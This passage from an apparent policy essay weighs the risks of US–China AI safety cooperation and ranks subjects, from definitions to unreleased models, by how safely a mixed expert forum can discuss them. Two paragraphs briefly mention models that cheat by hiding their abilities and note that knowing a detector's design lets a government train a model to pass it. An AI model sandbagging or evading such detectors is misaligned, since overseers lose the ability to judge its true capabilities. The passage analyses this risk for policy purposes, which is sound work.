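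Helping a rival with safety can also encourage it to take more risks. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which more investment in safety can raise the overall danger, because developers respond by deploying immature systems sooner. In the same model, competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. If the model is right, help that narrows the gap between two laboratories could make both sides less safe.

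Meetings are useful to intelligence services even when nobody breaks a rule. A visitor can learn who works on what, which problems remain unsolved and who might be open to a job offer. Each remark may be harmless, but a service can combine those it collects over years. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so American officials cannot rely on a Chinese scientist's good intentions. The country that is ahead also has more to lose from an equal exchange.

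If Chinese and American researchers jointly develop a way to detect a model that cheats by hiding its abilities, each government also learns what the detector looks for and could train a model to pass. This knowledge cannot be taken back once a rival has it, whereas a faulty standard can be withdrawn.

### Replies to the objection

Cooperation gives away less than opponents assume when the knowledge is already public. Laboratories in both countries read the same papers, and anyone can download the strongest open-weight Chinese models, so refusing to discuss published work would protect very little. Secrecy has also failed before. Hatz notes that Toby Ord used Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that key ideas would leak even from an AI laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. But expecting some leaks gives a government no reason to share its other secrets.

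Staying away also has drawbacks, as the Commerce Department concluded about standards meetings. One standards organisation told the department that Entity List companies might not disclose security flaws if the rules shut them out. The department's conclusion applied only to low-level technology, though, and does not justify sharing advanced methods.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the nuclear locks that specialists who have dealt with each other before can make later cooperation possible. It also accepts the objection about capability and suggests that Washington might do better to discuss risk-management protocols and incident reporting than technical subjects. This matches Bucknall and colleagues on protocols but leaves less room for joint verification research, which is technical.

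The objection is convincing for hardware, unreleased models and techniques that improve performance. It is weak for definitions, reporting forms and published research, from which a rival would learn little. In the difficult cases between these groups, a forum can reduce the danger by using openly available models and publishing whatever it develops. Publication puts the work within the legal exemption and prevents either side from gaining a private advantage, although it also helps anyone who wants to evade the test.

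### Subjects in order of safety

The export rules, Ding's cases and the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues suggest the following order of subjects for a forum of American, Chinese and Russian experts, from safest to least safe.

1. **Vocabulary and definitions.** Experts can agree on what counts as an incident, a frontier model or a loss of control by discussing public cases.
2. **Incident reporting.** A form, a deadline and a list of contacts reveal nothing about how a model works. Reports of real incidents would be more sensitive.
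3. **Reviews of published research.** The main danger is political pressure on the conclusions.
4. **Safety management.** Companies can compare how they decide to delay a release, provided that they leave out unreleased models.
5. **Tests of harmless skills on openly available models.** Work on hidden abilities can begin here.
6. **Methods for confirming a declared fact.** Software that checks which data a model learned from suits a mixed forum if outsiders can inspect the code.
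7. **Protection of model weights.** Experts can share general standards, but not the details of any laboratory's defences.
8. **Techniques for getting the best performance from a model.** Testers need them, and so do people who build stronger models. A forum should take up only those already in print.
9. **Inspection of chips and data centres.** Governments would need to negotiate access first, and discussion of chip design would require licences.
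10. **Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks.** Two governments might compare results privately, but a large forum should not hold the questions.
11. **Unreleased models and unpatched security flaws.** A mixed forum should not handle these at all. A government that needs to warn a rival about a flaw can do so through an official channel.
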